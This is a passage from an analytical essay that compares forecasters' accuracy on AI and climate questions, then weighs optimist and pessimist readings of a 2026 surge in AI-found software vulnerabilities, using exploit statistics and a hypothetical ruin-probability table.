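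By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

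Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

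That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Such questions provide very little evidence about whose estimates of rare disasters are right.

The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters in 2024, before these results came out. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI are a reason to be a little less confident in their low estimates for pandemics, since Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to develop. But four questions about AI tests are a weak basis for choosing between estimates of extinction risk that differ 140-fold.

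### The software flaws of 2026

Optimists and pessimists about AI now share a large set of figures from a wave of newly discovered software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws made public during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft published 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June.

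Optimists think defenders are clearing a backlog of flaws. Firefox's developers used the model to find 271 flaws that they had not known about. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that developers had until then fought attackers to a draw, mostly by making attacks expensive, but that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

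Dontje (2026) makes a similar case in *There's only so much code*. Most of the flaws come from old code in widely used products, so discoveries should level off and fall once developers have repaired that code and built AI checks into the writing of new code. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said in November that he saw signs of a peak. A few days later, Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, warned that a "tsunami" of flaws was coming and that there would be too little time to repair critical infrastructure. They may be thinking of different software, but how many serious flaws remain is a factual question, and we should know much of the answer within a year or two.

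Figures on actual attacks allow both readings. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, compares the number of published flaws with the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited:

| | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published flaws | +105% |
| Flaws known to be exploited | +37% |
| Exploited flaws relative to published flaws | −33% |

The last row follows from the first two, because 1.37/2.05 is about 0.67. An optimist can report that exploited flaws have fallen by a third relative to published ones, while a pessimist can report that attackers are exploiting over a third more flaws than before. The pessimist's measure is better for estimating harm, because finding thousands of harmless flaws in other people's software does not make a hospital safer. However, the number of exploited flaws had already risen by 30 per cent the year before, so AI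 has not yet brought the surge in attacks that some people feared. Rosendahl sees reason for continued caution but not for panic.

The list of exploited flaws can also falsely reassure people who check it too early. Dontje reports that, as of October, attackers had exploited only 3 of the 975 flaws that Microsoft published in September. But about a third of the flaws on the list date from 2025 or earlier, so attackers may still use many of September's flaws against organisations that never install the repairs.

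Pessimists pay more attention to speed. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers took an average of three days to exploit serious flaws, according to the security company Rapid7. Many organisations take much longer to respond. In the British survey mentioned earlier, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Repairs can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI tool built to find flaws this way.

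As the comment on Tabarrok's argument anticipated, attackers gain if attack and defence both become faster but some part of the defence still moves at human speed. An organisation that takes 14 days to install a repair is safe if attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, but it is exposed for 11 days if they need only three, however quickly AI wrote the repair. Schneier's condition therefore matters more than the number of flaws found, and whether defenders can meet it is an empirical question.

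Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked. An optimist can take this as evidence that AI has so far helped defenders more, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because using AI to prepare an attack may leave no trace.

None of these figures measures tail losses. The list counts a flaw in an obscure program the same as a flaw in Java, a programming language most large American companies use. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's computer. Optimists take this to mean that defenders are finding some of the most dangerous flaws first. Pessimists can reply that attackers with similar tools will find the same kind of flaw, and that one flaw in a shared system could cause losses in thousands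 of places at once.

The rush to repair software may itself cause failures. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite the suggestion that hurried repairs were partly responsible. Whatever caused those outages, a defence against frequent small attacks can create a rare large loss if many organisations install the same faulty repair.

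Anthropic itself combines the two readings. It expects powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warns that the transition may be "tumultuous". Whether such a transition is worth it depends on how long the benefits last and on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack from which a country could not recover. With AI, the chance is 1 in 500 in the first year, while old flaws are easy to find and many remain open, and 1 in 100,000 in every later year. (These figures are invented, and no cyberattack so far has come close to ruining a country.)

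| Period | Chance of ruin without AI | Chance of ruin with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| 10 years | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 0.30% |

The chance of ruin is higher with AI for about the first 22 years and lower after that. An optimist who looks a century ahead and a pessimist who looks a decade ahead could accept every number in the table and still reach opposite verdicts. If they chose the same period, they would agree on which path had the lower chance of ruin, but they might still disagree about whether people alive today should accept a more dangerous first year for the sake of people living a century from now.
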